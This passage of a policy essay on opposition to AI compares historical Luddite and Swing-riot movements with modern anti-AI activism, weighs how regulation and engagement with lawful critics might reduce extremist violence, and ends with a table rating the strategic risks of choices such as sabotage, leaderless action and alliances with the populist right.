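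Many modern admirers of the Luddites leave out the machine-breaking. Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, wants to revive the Luddites' refusal to let employers define progress, but thinks their machine-breaking arguably has little relevance now. Merchant has kept it in a harmless form. At his "Luddite tribunals", where audience members bring their own gadgets, a panel debates whether a device such as a doorbell camera does more harm than good, and smashes it if the panel decides against it.

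### What governments can do

Lubrano recommends that researchers count anti-technology attacks properly and that operators build infrastructure that can survive the loss of any one part. He also recommends that governments and companies protect the people most at risk, including researchers as well as chief executives, and that the authorities pursue violent networks while engaging with lawful critics. He argues that calling hostility to technology a security threat only supports the most radical people's account of how the system works.

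Engagement would presumably have to include some regulation, since people soon notice when a consultation changes nothing. Goedecke thinks even a token compromise, such as the knitters' bill of 1812, would have done a lot to calm the Luddites. Sun expects the conflict to end peacefully only with a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and shares out the gains from AI, though she admits she doesn't know what this would look like.

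One objection is that concessions reward violence. The Swing riots helped the Whigs in 1831, so a militant could reasonably conclude that arson works. But if governments refused every regulation that a firebomber also wanted, he could block policies that everyone else had a right to pursue. Governments can reduce the problem by responding visibly to votes, petitions and court cases, and by acting before an attack rather than right after one.

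Regulation won't satisfy committed extremists, because they have already decided that nobody can reform the system. It also won't do much about attackers with several grievances. The National reports that US prosecutors named opposition to data centres as just one of the motives behind a foiled plot against a martial-arts event at the White House in June 2026. Regulation might still help with the larger number of people who are angry but undecided, though nobody has tested this for AI. The nearest evidence is the UC Davis finding that people who gave up on politics tended to become more supportive of violence.

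It would also leave the far right less to offer. German master artisans turned to antisemites when no other party wanted their cause. Trump's government runs a similar risk with people who fear AI. Shepard and Birnbaum report that in September he called fears of catastrophe "a hoax" and belittled even the slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed. Johnson was readier to consider safeguards, and the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. That bill would address one real complaint but would not help people who fear losing their jobs.

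### The choices compared

None of the evidence behind these judgements is strong, since most of it comes from other causes or other centuries.

| Choice | Routes it may open | Routes it may close | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint platform with the populist right | Shared ideas; recruitment of followers | Public reaction, because critics are harder to dismiss as left-wing extremists | Moderate for damage to reputation; weak for followers changing sides |
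| Separate campaigns for the same vote | Few | Much the same as a joint platform | One clear success, in 2025 |
| Narrow demands | Recruitment, since any party can adopt them | Recruitment, if another party grants them first | Moderate, mostly historical |
| Rejecting technology as a whole | Borrowing by people who want a collapse | Recruitment by parties that hope to govern | Moderate for borrowing; weak otherwise |
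| Voting members and conduct rules | Takeover, if most members want it | Takeover by a small group | Moderate, from a few organisations |
| Leaderless action | Borrowing of names and attackers | Takeover, where members know each other | Moderate, from a few groups |
| Sabotage | Borrowing; public reaction | None that is clear | Mixed experiments on other causes; almost nothing on AI |
| Regulation and engagement with lawful critics | Public reaction, if it seems to reward violence | Recruitment; conspiracy belief | Plausible but untested |
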